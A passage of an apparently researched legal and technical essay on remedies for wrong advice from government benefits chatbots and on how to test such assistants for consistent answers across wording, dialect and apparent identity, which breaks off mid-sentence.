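The leading case on benefits advice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981). In a short interview in June 1974, Hansen asked Don Connelly, a Social Security Administration (SSA) employee, whether she could get mother's insurance benefits after her former husband's death. Connelly said no because the couple had divorced before the death, but Congress had changed that rule a year and a half earlier. He also didn't recommend that she file a written application, although the SSA's manual told staff to do so for anyone unsure of their eligibility. Hansen left without applying.

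She learned the truth in May 1975, applied, and received benefits for the previous 12 months, the most the law allowed. She argued that the agency should count the 12 months back from her talk with Connelly instead. The Supreme Court refused. Congress had made an application a condition of the benefit, a valid regulation said it had to be in writing, and a court could not waive either. The manual didn't help her, because it was a 13-volume internal handbook with no legal force. (The UK Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view of internal instructions in Mandalia's case.)

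The majority also thought Connelly's mistake did little harm, since Hansen could have applied at any time. Justice Marshall, dissenting, found this unrealistic. He reasoned that people who don't know the law give great weight to what an official tells them, and that Hansen didn't apply because Connelly had told her she was ineligible. Denise would not apply for the same reason if a chatbot gave her last year's income limit.

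In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the wrong advice also came from an out-of-date rule. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a federal disability annuity and drove a school bus part time. He asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. A specialist told him he would lose the annuity only if he earned over 80% of his old job's pay for two years running, and gave him an official form with the same rule. Congress had cut the period to one year in 1982. Richmond took overtime, earned $19,936 in 1986, and lost six months of payments worth $3,993.

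The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because, under the Constitution, only Congress can authorize spending from the Treasury, so an official's mistake can't create a right to money that a statute denies. The Court didn't decide whether estoppel could ever succeed in a case that doesn't involve public money. It also noted that the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits over federal employees' wrongs, excludes claims for misrepresentation.

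The Court also argued that the government can't expect perfect advice from hundreds of thousands of employees, and that if it had to pay for their errors it would give less advice, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. This argument is weaker for a chatbot, because an agency can test one system with thousands of questions before launch and correct it everywhere at once, which it can't do with its staff. But liability could still lead an agency to give less advice, since it could switch the chatbot off to avoid the risk.

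*Richmond* concerns payments that a statute forbids, but Denise is entitled to SNAP. Her problem, like Hansen's, is the missing application. State courts have their own versions of estoppel, and federal SNAP regulations require a state to restore up to 12 months of benefits lost through its own error. Denise would have to persuade the state that a wrong answer from its official assistant counts as such an error even though she never applied. Her position is worse if she is already on SNAP and the assistant wrongly tells her not to report a raise. States generally have to recover overpayments even when the agency caused them, so she would still owe the $290.

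### The Social Security misinformation rule

Congress responded to *Hansen* in 1989. It created a "deemed" filing date for people who didn't apply for Social Security or Supplemental Security Income (SSI, a payment for poor people who are old or disabled) because an SSA officer or employee misinformed them (Federal Register, 1994). The Social Security version is in 42 U.S.C. 402(j)(5), with details in 20 CFR 404.633.

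The Social Security Administration's regulation *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* gives the example of Mrs. Smith, a widow who asks about widow's benefits at 60. An employee tells her she must be 62. She comes back at 62, learns that she could have had the benefits for two years, and applies. The agency can treat her application as filed on the day of the bad advice, or on the day she met all the other conditions, if that was later.

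She has to show that the information was incorrect, misleading or incomplete, given the facts she provided or facts the employee knew or should have known. She must also show that she asked specifically about eligibility and that the answer caused her not to apply. The agency prefers written proof, such as a letter addressed to her or its own record of the call. It also considers other evidence, like a statement from a neighbor who came along, but it won't accept her word alone.

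Under the Social Security Administration's staff manual, *Misinformation* (2023), staff should decide for the claimant unless they have reasonable doubt or clear contrary evidence. The employee who gave the advice may not decide the claim, and the claimant can appeal the result. So Congress gave people who receive wrong advice a remedy that includes a decision and an appeal, at least for these benefits.

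The regulation's wording suggests that a chatbot doesn't count as an "employee". It refers to employees acting in their official capacity, extends the word only to officers, and lists a statement from the employee among the possible evidence. The manual also excludes general information on the agency's website from what counts as misinformation, because that information covers the basics and leaves out exceptions.

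A claimant could answer that the exclusion fits a web page better than a chat. If Mrs. Smith types that she is a widow, gives her age and gets a reply about her own case, the exchange is much closer to an interview than to a pamphlet. The manual already treats State Department staff abroad as SSA employees because they stand in for SSA staff, and a chatbot that takes over the inquiry desk arguably does the same. This is a good argument about what Congress was trying to fix, but the text supports it less because State Department staff are at least government employees. An agency or court that reads the statute literally would probably reject it. Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words about automated services.

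The same word, "employee", limits two other protections. Under the Social Security Administration's *Misinformation From an Official Source* (2024), people who were overpaid because they relied on wrong advice from an official source are not at fault, and the agency waives the debt. An official source is an SSA employee or another government employee whom the person reasonably believed to be connected with the benefits. Someone misled by a chatbot would have to rely on the fallback for people who misunderstood the rules, and whether it applies depends on the circumstances. Another provision, reproduced by TRAC, protects people who missed an appeal deadline because an officer or employee misled them about the consequences of reapplying instead. A claimant who got the advice "just try again next year" from a chatbot would want this protection.

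### Germany, Britain and Canada

In Germany, section 14 of the first book of the Social Code (SGB I) gives everyone a right to advice about their rights and duties under the code, and the responsible benefits agency must provide it. If a file shows an obviously useful option that the claimant has missed, the agency may have to mention it without being asked.

The courts have added a remedy, the social-law claim to restoration (*sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*). It applies if the agency breached a duty, usually the duty to advise, the breach made the claimant lose a social benefit, and the agency can correct the result by a step the law allows. The claimant doesn't have to prove fault. A typical use is to treat a late application as on time, and Hansen would probably have won this way. The remedy can't make up for an unmet condition of entitlement, such as having a disability, and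 courts normally limit back payments to four years.

A claimant can also sue for damages in the civil courts. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice considered a claim for more than €50,000 involving a severely disabled man who had received basic welfare for years. His mother, who looked after his affairs, didn't know that he might qualify for a disability pension. The court held that the welfare office should have told her to consult the pension insurer, even though the office didn't pay pensions itself.

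Section 14 puts the duty on the agency rather than on a particular employee. An agency that answers through a chatbot should therefore find it hard to deny responsibility for the answer. A court could still ask, however, whether the claimant had requested individual advice or only read general information.

In Britain, people who lose money through official mistakes often seek redress for maladministration, which covers poor administration whether or not it was unlawful. The Department for Work and Pensions can compensate them for lost entitlement, other financial loss and sometimes distress. A dissatisfied claimant can go to the Independent Case Examiner and then, through a member of Parliament, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. A chatbot's error fits this scheme easily, because redress depends on what the department did wrong, whether through a person or a machine.

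The weakness is that payment is discretionary. In March 2024 the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the department told women born in the 1950s about the rise in their state pension age, and recommended paying each of them £1,000 to £2,950. In December 2024 the government apologized but refused to pay.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada offered only a coupon.

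Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

This ruling doesn't settle the liability of every chatbot operator, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and the airline's duty of care came from its commercial relationship with a customer. A benefits office has no such relationship with Denise, and the US government is immune from claims of this type. Still, the tribunal's point about the website is persuasive, and it is awkward for an agency that invites people to ask a chatbot about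 their benefits and then treats the answer as too general to rely on.

### Simple answers to complicated law

All these remedies depend on somebody noticing the mistake. Blank and Osofsky (2023) explain in *Automated Agencies* why that often doesn't happen. They studied automated tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law, including the immigration service's chatbot, Emma, and the tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant. They also interviewed officials who ran such tools.

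The main idea in *Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) is "simplexity", which means presenting the law as simple without showing its complexity or actually simplifying it. In one example, a taxpayer asks the tax assistant whether she can deduct the cost of artificial teeth. The assistant answers yes but leaves out the exceptions and conditions in the tax code, so the answer is easy to use but may be wrong for her.

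Some officials didn't think their tools could be wrong. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved every answer in advance. On this view, the worst a tool can do is give an approved answer to a different question, but that is no better for the person asking than a false answer. Some officials also believed that people didn't rely on the tools, although Emma had answered more than 35 million inquiries.

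Blank and Osofsky argue that these errors fall mainly on people without advisers. A wealthy taxpayer's lawyer reads the statute and ignores a simplified answer that favors the government, while everyone else follows it. An auditor may also correct someone whom a tool encouraged to claim too much, but nobody has any reason to look for errors that discouraged someone from claiming.

They don't conclude that agencies should scrap the tools. In 2021 the tax agency's phone staff answered only 11% of calls, and its written guides can run to hundreds of pages. The tools also gave everyone the same response to a common question, which different phone agents might not. But Lawsky points out in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that these programs use what people type to choose among prewritten texts. Agencies that replace them with a language model that writes each reply afresh lose a guarantee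 of consistency they may not have known they had.

### The records a claimant needs

None of the federal agencies in the study offered a public archive of its tool's old answers. Such an archive would let a claimant look up the answer a scripted tool gave on a given date, but it wouldn't be enough for a language model, which can give two people different answers on the same afternoon. For the same reason, a right answer today doesn't show that the claimant got a right answer in March, so the claimant needs a copy of the original conversation.

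Moffatt had a screenshot, but a benefits claimant should save more than the reply, because the test under the misinformation rule is whether the answer was wrong given the facts she supplied. She needs the whole chat, including her own messages and the full reply, along with the date and time and the name of the service. It also helps to write down at once what she did because of the answer, such as "It said I earned too much, so I didn't apply," because she will have to prove that causal link later.

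The agency should also log the model version, the operator's instructions and the documents the system retrieved. With these it can work out what went wrong and find other people who got the same bad answer, which is practically impossible with unrecorded phone calls. The log will contain income and health details, so the agency has to limit who can read it and tell people that it exists. Deleting it quickly would protect privacy but destroy evidence that people may need much later, as Mrs. Smith did when she discovered her mistake after two years. Letting people download their own copy solves part of this problem, though many won't think of it until they need it.

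The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended such copies in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), after Blank and Osofsky reported to it. ACUS advises agencies to let people obtain a written record with date and time stamps, and to keep a searchable public archive of updates. It also advises any agency that thinks it may depart from its tool's answer to say so prominently, including in the record itself.

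ACUS is more cautious about reliance than Blank and Osofsky. It asks agencies to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defense against penalties, while Blank and Osofsky would let people hold an agency to its tool's general statements, meaning those that don't depend on the user's answers to questions. A defense against penalties wouldn't help Denise, because she has lost a benefit and isn't being penalized. ACUS's advice is unusual in covering information services directly, and it lists consistency among the reasons for using them. But the advice isn't binding, addresses only federal agencies, and doesn't include testing whether equivalent questions get the same answer.

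### US rules on government AI

Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, announced in April 2025 (White House, 2025), governs federal agencies' own use of AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum with a similar structure (Federation of American Scientists). Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" (quoted in Jordan, 2025, *Accelerating Federal AI*) for a decision with a binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety (Akin, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*).

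An agency must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor their performance, and give affected people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and must publicly disclose any waivers, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

A system that decided disability claims would plainly be high-impact, but a chatbot that explains the rules probably isn't, because the agency doesn't base any decision on its output. An agency could reasonably read "principal basis" to include a claimant's reliance on the chatbot when she decides that applying is pointless, but it doesn't have to. The memorandum calls for consistent remedies and appeals, not consistent answers, and its requirements for the system itself concern performance and adverse effects.

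M-25-21 also doesn't bind the states, which run SNAP and Medicaid. In April 2024, the Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services each published guidance for states on AI in benefits programs. Both followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and drew on the memorandum that M-25-21 replaced. They are therefore best treated as checklists. They covered benefits administration generally, including information services, but concentrated on systems that affect people's rights. They addressed accuracy, bias and human oversight but set no standard for consistency between answers.

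SNAP has a firmer limit that predates any AI policy. Federal law requires public employees hired under merit rules to certify that a household is eligible. This restricts which parts of the eligibility decision a state can automate, but it doesn't cover a chatbot whose answers discourage someone from applying.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law and expressly mentions public benefits. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list would cover the model that drafted Carol's refusal, but not a general chatbot that Denise uses at home, because the chatbot's provider didn't design it for a public authority to assess claims.

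An official assistant may or may not be evaluating eligibility. If it only explains the income limit, it isn't evaluating anyone. If it takes Denise's wages and household size and replies that she qualifies, it is evaluating her eligibility in the ordinary sense, even though an official will decide later. Under the Act, the answer depends on the provider's intended purpose, as shown in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A "for information only" disclaimer is therefore some evidence that the assistant isn't meant to evaluate eligibility, but a provider that also advertises an eligibility checker will struggle to rely on it.

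The Act comes closer to demanding consistency than any of the American documents. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them. A tester could argue that a system isn't robust if its answer changes with a claimant's spelling. That reading seems sound, but the article sets no limit on how often answers may differ, and a provider could reply that consistent average accuracy is enough. The Act also requires providers to look for bias in their data, and many public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a system.

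The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for uses such as benefits to 2 December 2027. Agencies should confirm that date in the consolidated text before planning around it. Public authorities have until August 2030 for some systems already in use. The Act's rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026. The rule covers information services as well as decisions, but a chatbot that complies with it can still give Denise the wrong income limit.

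## Defining equivalent questions and material differences

Denise and Carol are clearly asking the same question, because both give a wage of $1,710 and a household of one. Other pairs of messages are harder to judge. A tester who compares thousands of pairs needs a definition of "the same question" that also settles the hard cases, and a rule for when a difference between two replies matters.

### The formal requirement

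Let $x$ be the legally relevant facts together with the question, $w$ the wording, and $z$ the identity cues, meaning anything in the conversation that suggests who the asker is, such as a name, a stated background or a way of writing. Let $m$ be the material content of the reply, which is the part that could change what the person receives, does or forgoes. The legal duty to ignore irrelevant differences then becomes

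$$P(m \mid x, w, z) = P(m \mid x, w', z')$$

for any two wordings and any two sets of identity cues. In other words, people with the same facts should have the same chance of each material answer.

The equation isn't enough, because a model that answers at random can satisfy it. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of telling each woman to apply and a 30% chance of turning her away. Neither has an advantage, but they get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Denise would get opposite answers just as often if she sent the same message twice. This disagreement rate for identical text is the repeat noise. For a question with one correct answer, the requirement therefore has to exclude chance as well, so that $m = g(x)$ and the facts alone determine the material content.

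In a test, $x$ becomes a base scenario, which is one set of relevant facts plus one question. A policy expert has checked the answer. A variant changes the wording, dialect, language or apparent asker but keeps the relevant facts the same. A positive control changes a relevant fact, so the answer should change too. For example, if Carol's wage rises to $1,750, she fails the gross income test.

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets up the same pair of tests for criminal law, to check whether a change in a model's answer is legally justified rather than just whether the answer changed. When the researchers altered facts in ways that should change which statutes apply, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored only 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer. That score credits any change, even to another wrong answer, so they report the correctness of the chosen statutes separately, at 0.69.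 A benefits test should also report correctness separately for its positive controls.

No fixed list can separate facts from identity cues. Whether Denise is 44 or 54 makes no difference to the gross income test, but federal rules exempt households with a member aged 60 or over from that test, so a message from a 61-year-old is a different base scenario. Someone who knows the rules has to sort the characteristics for each question, as was done for the SNAP_scenarios dataset.

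### Individual fairness, counterfactual fairness and group averages

The equation is a special case of what computer scientists call individual fairness, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency". Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define it for a procedure $M$ that gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes. The procedure is fair if, for any two people $i$ and $j$,

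$$D(M(i), M(j)) \le d(i, j)$$

where $d$ measures how different the people are for the task at hand and $D$ measures how different their distributions are. Denise and Carol have the same relevant facts, so $d = 0$ and their distributions must be identical.

When two people's facts differ slightly, the condition allows only a slight difference in outcome, but benefits law can require a large one. Someone who earns $1,729 passes the gross income test and someone who earns $1,730 fails it, so a $d$ based on income would forbid a distinction that the law requires. A tester can avoid this by setting $d$ to 0 when the relevant facts match and to 1 when they differ. When $d$ is 1, the condition imposes no limit, because the usual measure of $D$ never exceeds 1. Positive controls are therefore necessary, because individual fairness alone can't show that a model responds to a difference when it should.

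Dwork and colleagues consider choosing $d$ one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want $d$ to be public, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organization could propose it. Choosing $d$ is easier for benefits agencies than for lenders or universities because statutes and policy manuals already list most of the facts that matter.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask instead whether a person would have got the same decision if she had belonged to a different group. In one of their examples, a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If people of one race also tend to like red cars but drive no more aggressively, they pay more for no good reason, and the insurer can't fix this by deleting race from its records. Wording can cause the same problem in a benefits assistant. If the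 model treats slang as a sign of ineligibility, removing Carol's name and race from the conversation doesn't help her.

But under their definition, changing a person's group also changes everything that group membership causes. If Carol had been white all her life, she might have had a better-paid job and might not qualify for SNAP. A decision based on income would then generally fail the test, although the law requires the office to look at income. The requirement for a benefits assistant is narrower, because it holds $x$ fixed and changes only the cues. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that counterfactual and individual fairness become indistinguishable when only the protected attribute changes.

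Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied this narrower version to software that detects abusive comments by swapping identity words and comparing the scores. The software rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They also warn about "asymmetric counterfactuals", pairs that shouldn't get the same answer, such as "That's so gay", which is an insult, and "That's so straight", which isn't. In benefits questions, "I'm a citizen" and "I'm here on a student visa" are such a pair, because immigration status affects eligibility for SNAP.

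Equal approval rates across groups are a different goal from consistent answers to equivalent questions. Demographic parity means the office approves the same share of each group, and equality of opportunity means it approves the same share of the eligible people in each group. An office could meet both standards and still refuse Carol, as long as it also refused enough people who write formally. If the benefit is income-tested, an office could also treat every matched pair alike and fail demographic parity because one group has higher wages, and that failure would not be a sign of unfairness.

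### Which differences are material

The requirement covers only material content, so testers need a checklist for finding it in a reply.

| Item | Material difference | Immaterial difference |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "You should qualify" / "You earn too much" | "You should qualify" / "Yes, it looks like you can get SNAP" |
| Amount | $58 a month / $248 a month | "$58" / "a bit under $60" |
| Deadline | 90 days to appeal / no deadline mentioned | "90 days" / the date on which the 90 days end |
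| Documents required | Pay stubs / pay stubs and a birth certificate | "Pay stubs" / "proof of what your job pays you" |
| Appeal route | Ask for a fair hearing / try again next year | A hearing explained in one sentence / in three |
| Refusal to answer | An answer / "I can't discuss eligibility" | Two refusals in different words |
| Referral | The state SNAP office / a food bank only | The office's number before the explanation / after it |

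Omissions count as material differences. If both replies tell the women that the office was wrong to refuse them, but only Denise's mentions the 90-day deadline, Carol may miss her chance to appeal even though everything she read was true. Differences in hedging count if they could change what a person does. "You probably qualify" and "You should qualify" both lead to an application, whereas "You might not qualify, and it's a long process" could put someone off applying.

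The tester should compare the answers at the end of both conversations and also count any unnecessary clarifying questions. A clarifying question is one the assistant asks to obtain a missing fact before it answers. Suppose Denise gets an answer at once, but Carol first has to confirm her income, which she has already stated. Even if Carol then gets the same answer, some people in her position would have given up before getting it.

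Everything else may vary, including the reply's language, length, reading level and examples. The tone may be warm or businesslike, but not disrespectful. A reply that gives Carol the correct answer but first tells her to write properly still fails, because it humiliates her and she may not come back. Reading level needs care because a model can easily drop a condition when it simplifies a reply.

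A tester therefore has to compare the meaning of the replies, not their exact wording. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) make the same distinction for company policies and insurance terms in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They accept personal touches in the conversation but want the core information to stay the same. Their formula requires equal expected "information content", which they measure partly by entropy, a statistical measure of uncertainty. This requirement is too weak for benefits, because "you qualify" and "you don't qualify" can carry the same amount of information.

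### Hard cases of equivalence

Suppose Carol writes "my boyfriend stay with me". In African American English, "stay" can mean "live". The teaching page *How Speakers of AAE Use stay* gives the example "My cousin, he stay in the city". The usage extends beyond African American English. The American Dialect Society's 2009 email discussion *"to stay" vs. "to live" (reside)* quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which records it in Scotland, South Africa, India and the United States. In her reply, Lee (2009) quotes the man who started the discussion, who had taught for years at a historically Black university in North Carolina and reported that all his students used "stay" this way.

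"My boyfriend stay with me" and "I live with my partner" are therefore variants of one base scenario. "My boyfriend stays over on weekends" isn't, because he apparently has a home elsewhere. A model that treats the two "stay" sentences as equivalent gets one of them wrong. If he earns $1,500 a month and SNAP counts him in the household, the couple's $3,210 is well above the limit for two people. But SNAP generally groups people who both live together and usually buy and prepare food together, with special rules for spouses and for parents and children. Neither "stay with me" nor "live with my partner" shows whether the couple buys and prepares food together, so the model should ask both women the same question about that.

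Dialect wording can also indicate when something happened. In African American English, "I been told them about my raise" means that the speaker told them long ago. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) found that language models of that time misread this use of "been". A model that makes this mistake could warn someone about a reporting deadline she met months earlier.

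These examples complicate the formal requirement because the model has to infer the facts, $x$, from a message, and an identity cue can help it do so. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gave ChatGPT words such as "bonnet", which is usually a hat in American English and part of a car in British English. ChatGPT chose the American meaning 46% of the time when the user claimed to be American and 36% when the user claimed to be British. A benefits assistant may reasonably use dialect in the same way to understand a sentence, but once it has the facts, the cues should have no further effect. It's also safer for the assistant to rely on the grammar of the message than to guess the writer's race, perhaps from a name alone. If the meaning is still unclear, it should ask the user.

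Some people assume in their question that they don't qualify. "I make too much for stamps at $1,710, right?" contains the same facts as "Can I get stamps at $1,710?", but the correct reply to the first is "No, you're under the limit" and to the second is "Yes, you're under the limit". A tester who compares only the first word would count these correct replies as a disagreement. The tester would also miss real contradictions, such as one in *FramingQA* (2026), where a model answered yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Testers should score the verdict about the claimant rather than the word "yes".

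"How long do I have to wait to reapply, since I make too much?" is about a different issue, so it should be a separate base scenario. Its expert answer should correct the false assumption before dealing with reapplying.

People also differ in how much information they volunteer. Suppose Denise and Carol are both half-time college students, which can disqualify someone from SNAP unless an exemption applies. Denise mentions it and Carol doesn't. Their circumstances are the same, but their messages aren't equivalent because only Denise's contains that fact. The assistant can't base Carol's answer on a fact it doesn't have, but it should ask her whether she's a student or give a conditional answer such as "Yes, unless you're in college." Once she supplies the fact, her answer should match Denise's. The worst outcome would be for the assistant to guess from an identity cue, for instance by assuming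 that young people with one kind of name are students and others aren't.

If Denise adds an irrelevant fact, such as her sister living in another town, her message is still a variant of the original, and the answer should stay the same.

The same facts can require different answers in different states. A raise that Denise must report within weeks in Connecticut could be reported later in Massachusetts, where the threshold is higher. A message that moves her from Connecticut to Massachusetts is therefore a positive control, because it should change the answer. The state belongs in $x$, and so does the date, because the income limit changed on 1 October.

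Different correct answers in two states don't breach the requirement, but a model may be much more accurate on one state's rules than another's. The nearest available evidence concerns data protection law. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models on the EU's rules and Saudi Arabia's, in English and Arabic. Accuracy was 89–93% on EU law and 29–46% on Saudi law, and the language of the question made little consistent difference. The gap between American states is probably smaller, because they share federal SNAP rules. Still, an assistant that serves several states needs an accuracy figure for each. If it gives everyone in one state another state's threshold, its answers there will match, so comparing variants within that state won't reveal the error.

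### How accuracy limits agreement

Suppose 1,000 yes/no questions each come in two variants, and the assistant is 90% accurate on both, so it gets 100 questions wrong in each set. Its answers to the two variants never disagree if it gets the same 100 questions wrong both times, but they disagree on 200 questions, or 20%, if the errors don't overlap. Now suppose it is 90% accurate on formal messages and 80% accurate on dialect messages. Even if all 100 questions it gets wrong in the formal set are among the 200 it gets wrong in the dialect set, only the formal writer gets the right answer to the other 100, so the disagreement rate is at least 10%.

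In general, if the error rates are $a$ and $b$ and together come to no more than 100%, the disagreement rate $D$ satisfies

$$|a - b| \le D \le a + b$$

for questions with two possible answers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who compared the mistakes of people and image-recognition software, also give a formula for agreement by chance. Two decision makers with accuracies $p$ and $q$ whose errors are independent agree on a share $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ of cases. The rest is the disagreement in the middle column below.

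| Accuracy on the two variants | Least possible disagreement | Disagreement if errors are independent | Greatest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| 90% and 90% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 95% and 95% | 0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 99% and 99% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

Amounts behave slightly differently, because two wrong amounts can also differ from each other. Errors on the same questions then no longer guarantee agreement.

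In practice, a model's errors on two wordings usually overlap, since a hard question is hard in any wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems, where it was about 94% accurate. If its errors had been independent, the result for the original wording would have differed from the most common result across rewordings on nearly 12% of problems, but it differed on only 3%. On short factual questions, the model's accuracy was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote, yet the result changed on 14% of the questions. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same while many individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same for four systems that interpret pathology images. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8–23% of their answers.

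The bounds show that an accuracy gap between two groups of variants guarantees disagreement, so an operator can't remove the disagreement without closing the gap. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, where they show that chance-corrected agreement can't be high when two accuracies differ substantially. The bounds also let a tester estimate errors without an answer key. When two answers disagree on a yes/no question with one correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 12% means that at least 6% of all the answers are wrong. But a disagreement rate of zero is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

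### The consistently wrong assistant

Critics of a consistency requirement can point out that a useless assistant can meet it perfectly. An assistant that tells everybody "You don't qualify", or tells everybody to call the office, has a disagreement rate and a directional gap of zero.

The objection is correct but limited, and fairness researchers accept it. Dwork and colleagues observe that a procedure that treats everyone identically always satisfies their condition. They therefore add a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome is, and look for the fair procedure with the lowest expected loss. Kusner and colleagues likewise point out that their definition does not depend on how good the predictions are.

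Some models are consistent but often wrong. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models multiple-choice questions, each in six wordings. Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated among larger models (0.79) but negatively correlated among smaller ones (−0.51), so the most consistent small models were often wrong. On every benchmark, six models had almost the same accuracy as one another, between 22% and 27%, which suggests that they chose the same option number every time. A model can also be consistent because it rarely answers. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment, the small model Qwen-2.5 7B was among the most consistent on factual questions, changing its result on only 1.8% of them, but it answered 0.4% correctly and didn't attempt about 97%.

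A more realistic danger is that an operator fixes an inconsistency by making the better answers worse. If an assistant is 90% accurate for formal writers and 80% for dialect writers, it can reach full agreement by improving for dialect writers or by getting worse for formal writers. Getting worse is easy, because the operator can tell the model to refuse any question that is difficult for it in either wording. This removes the disagreement, but formal writers lose 100 correct answers per thousand questions.

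The requirement therefore needs a minimum accuracy that each group of variants must meet separately. It also needs a minimum answer rate, which is the share of questions within the service's remit that get a real answer. Otherwise, an operator could meet the accuracy minimum by answering only easy questions. An assistant that answers 300 out of 1,000 questions and gets 297 right can advertise 99% accuracy, although 703 people leave without a correct answer. Questions outside the remit, such as a request to draft a divorce agreement, shouldn't count toward the answer rate. The assistant should refuse these and give everyone the same referral.

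Faghih and colleagues combine these concerns by measuring the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording. An assistant that refuses everyone scores zero, as does one that is consistently wrong. Adding more wordings can lower the score but not raise it, so scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of wordings per question. The measure also doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from unstable answers, which need different fixes.

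Accuracy alone does not make an assistant consistent unless it is always right, and no current assistant is. At 90% accuracy, up to a fifth of matched pairs can get opposite answers. Accuracy also has no clear meaning where the law leaves the office a choice, such as whether to excuse a missed interview. An expert may accept either answer, but Carol and Denise can still expect the same one if they missed their interviews for the same reason.

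## Do answers change with who seems to be asking?

An assistant's mistakes may affect everyone equally, or mostly affect people who write or describe themselves in a certain way. Researchers test for this by asking a model the same question many times and changing only an identity cue. The cues include names, stated backgrounds, dialects, other languages and real people's earlier conversations with a chatbot.

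If the answers change, the model may have inferred who is asking and applied a stereotype. It may have misread the dialect and worked from the wrong facts. Or the earlier conversation may have affected the answer, as a chat about luxury hotels could do no matter who wrote it. An operator has to know which of these happened, because teaching a model African American English grammar won't correct a change caused by earlier messages about hotels.

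### Real conversations before benefits questions

The best-known experiment that covers benefits is by Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The participants also reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. Kearney and colleagues gave two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, 100 questions about eligibility for 50 US benefits. They placed each conversation before each question, as if the same person had gone on to ask it.

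ChatGPT drafted the benefits questions, and the researchers checked them against eligibility rules on the US government's website. Each benefit has one question from somebody who qualifies and one from somebody who doesn't. In one question, a tribal member with limited income asks about a financial assistance program. Some questions ask whether anything might disqualify the user, so "Yes" can mean that the user is ineligible. The researchers therefore scored whether each answer said the user was eligible, not whether it said "Yes".

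The models had to reply "Yes" or "No", and Kearney and colleagues calculated two statistics from the probability of each word. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a group's probabilities differ detectably from those of a reference group, such as men. Bias is the average direction of the difference over all the questions. Suppose a model leans toward women on 25 questions, leans equally far toward men on another 25, and shows no difference on the remaining 50. Its sensitivity to gender is 50% and its bias is zero.

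Both Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible for benefits. Qwen3's answers to the benefits questions varied much more with the user's identity than Llama 3's did. The study also covered medical, legal, political and salary questions. In some of the five subjects, the answers to more than half the questions changed for Black users or for women.

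### How much the benefits answers moved

These percentages sound alarming, but they don't show how many people would get a different answer. The bias coefficients are in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a favorable answer. A coefficient $\beta$ changes $p$ to

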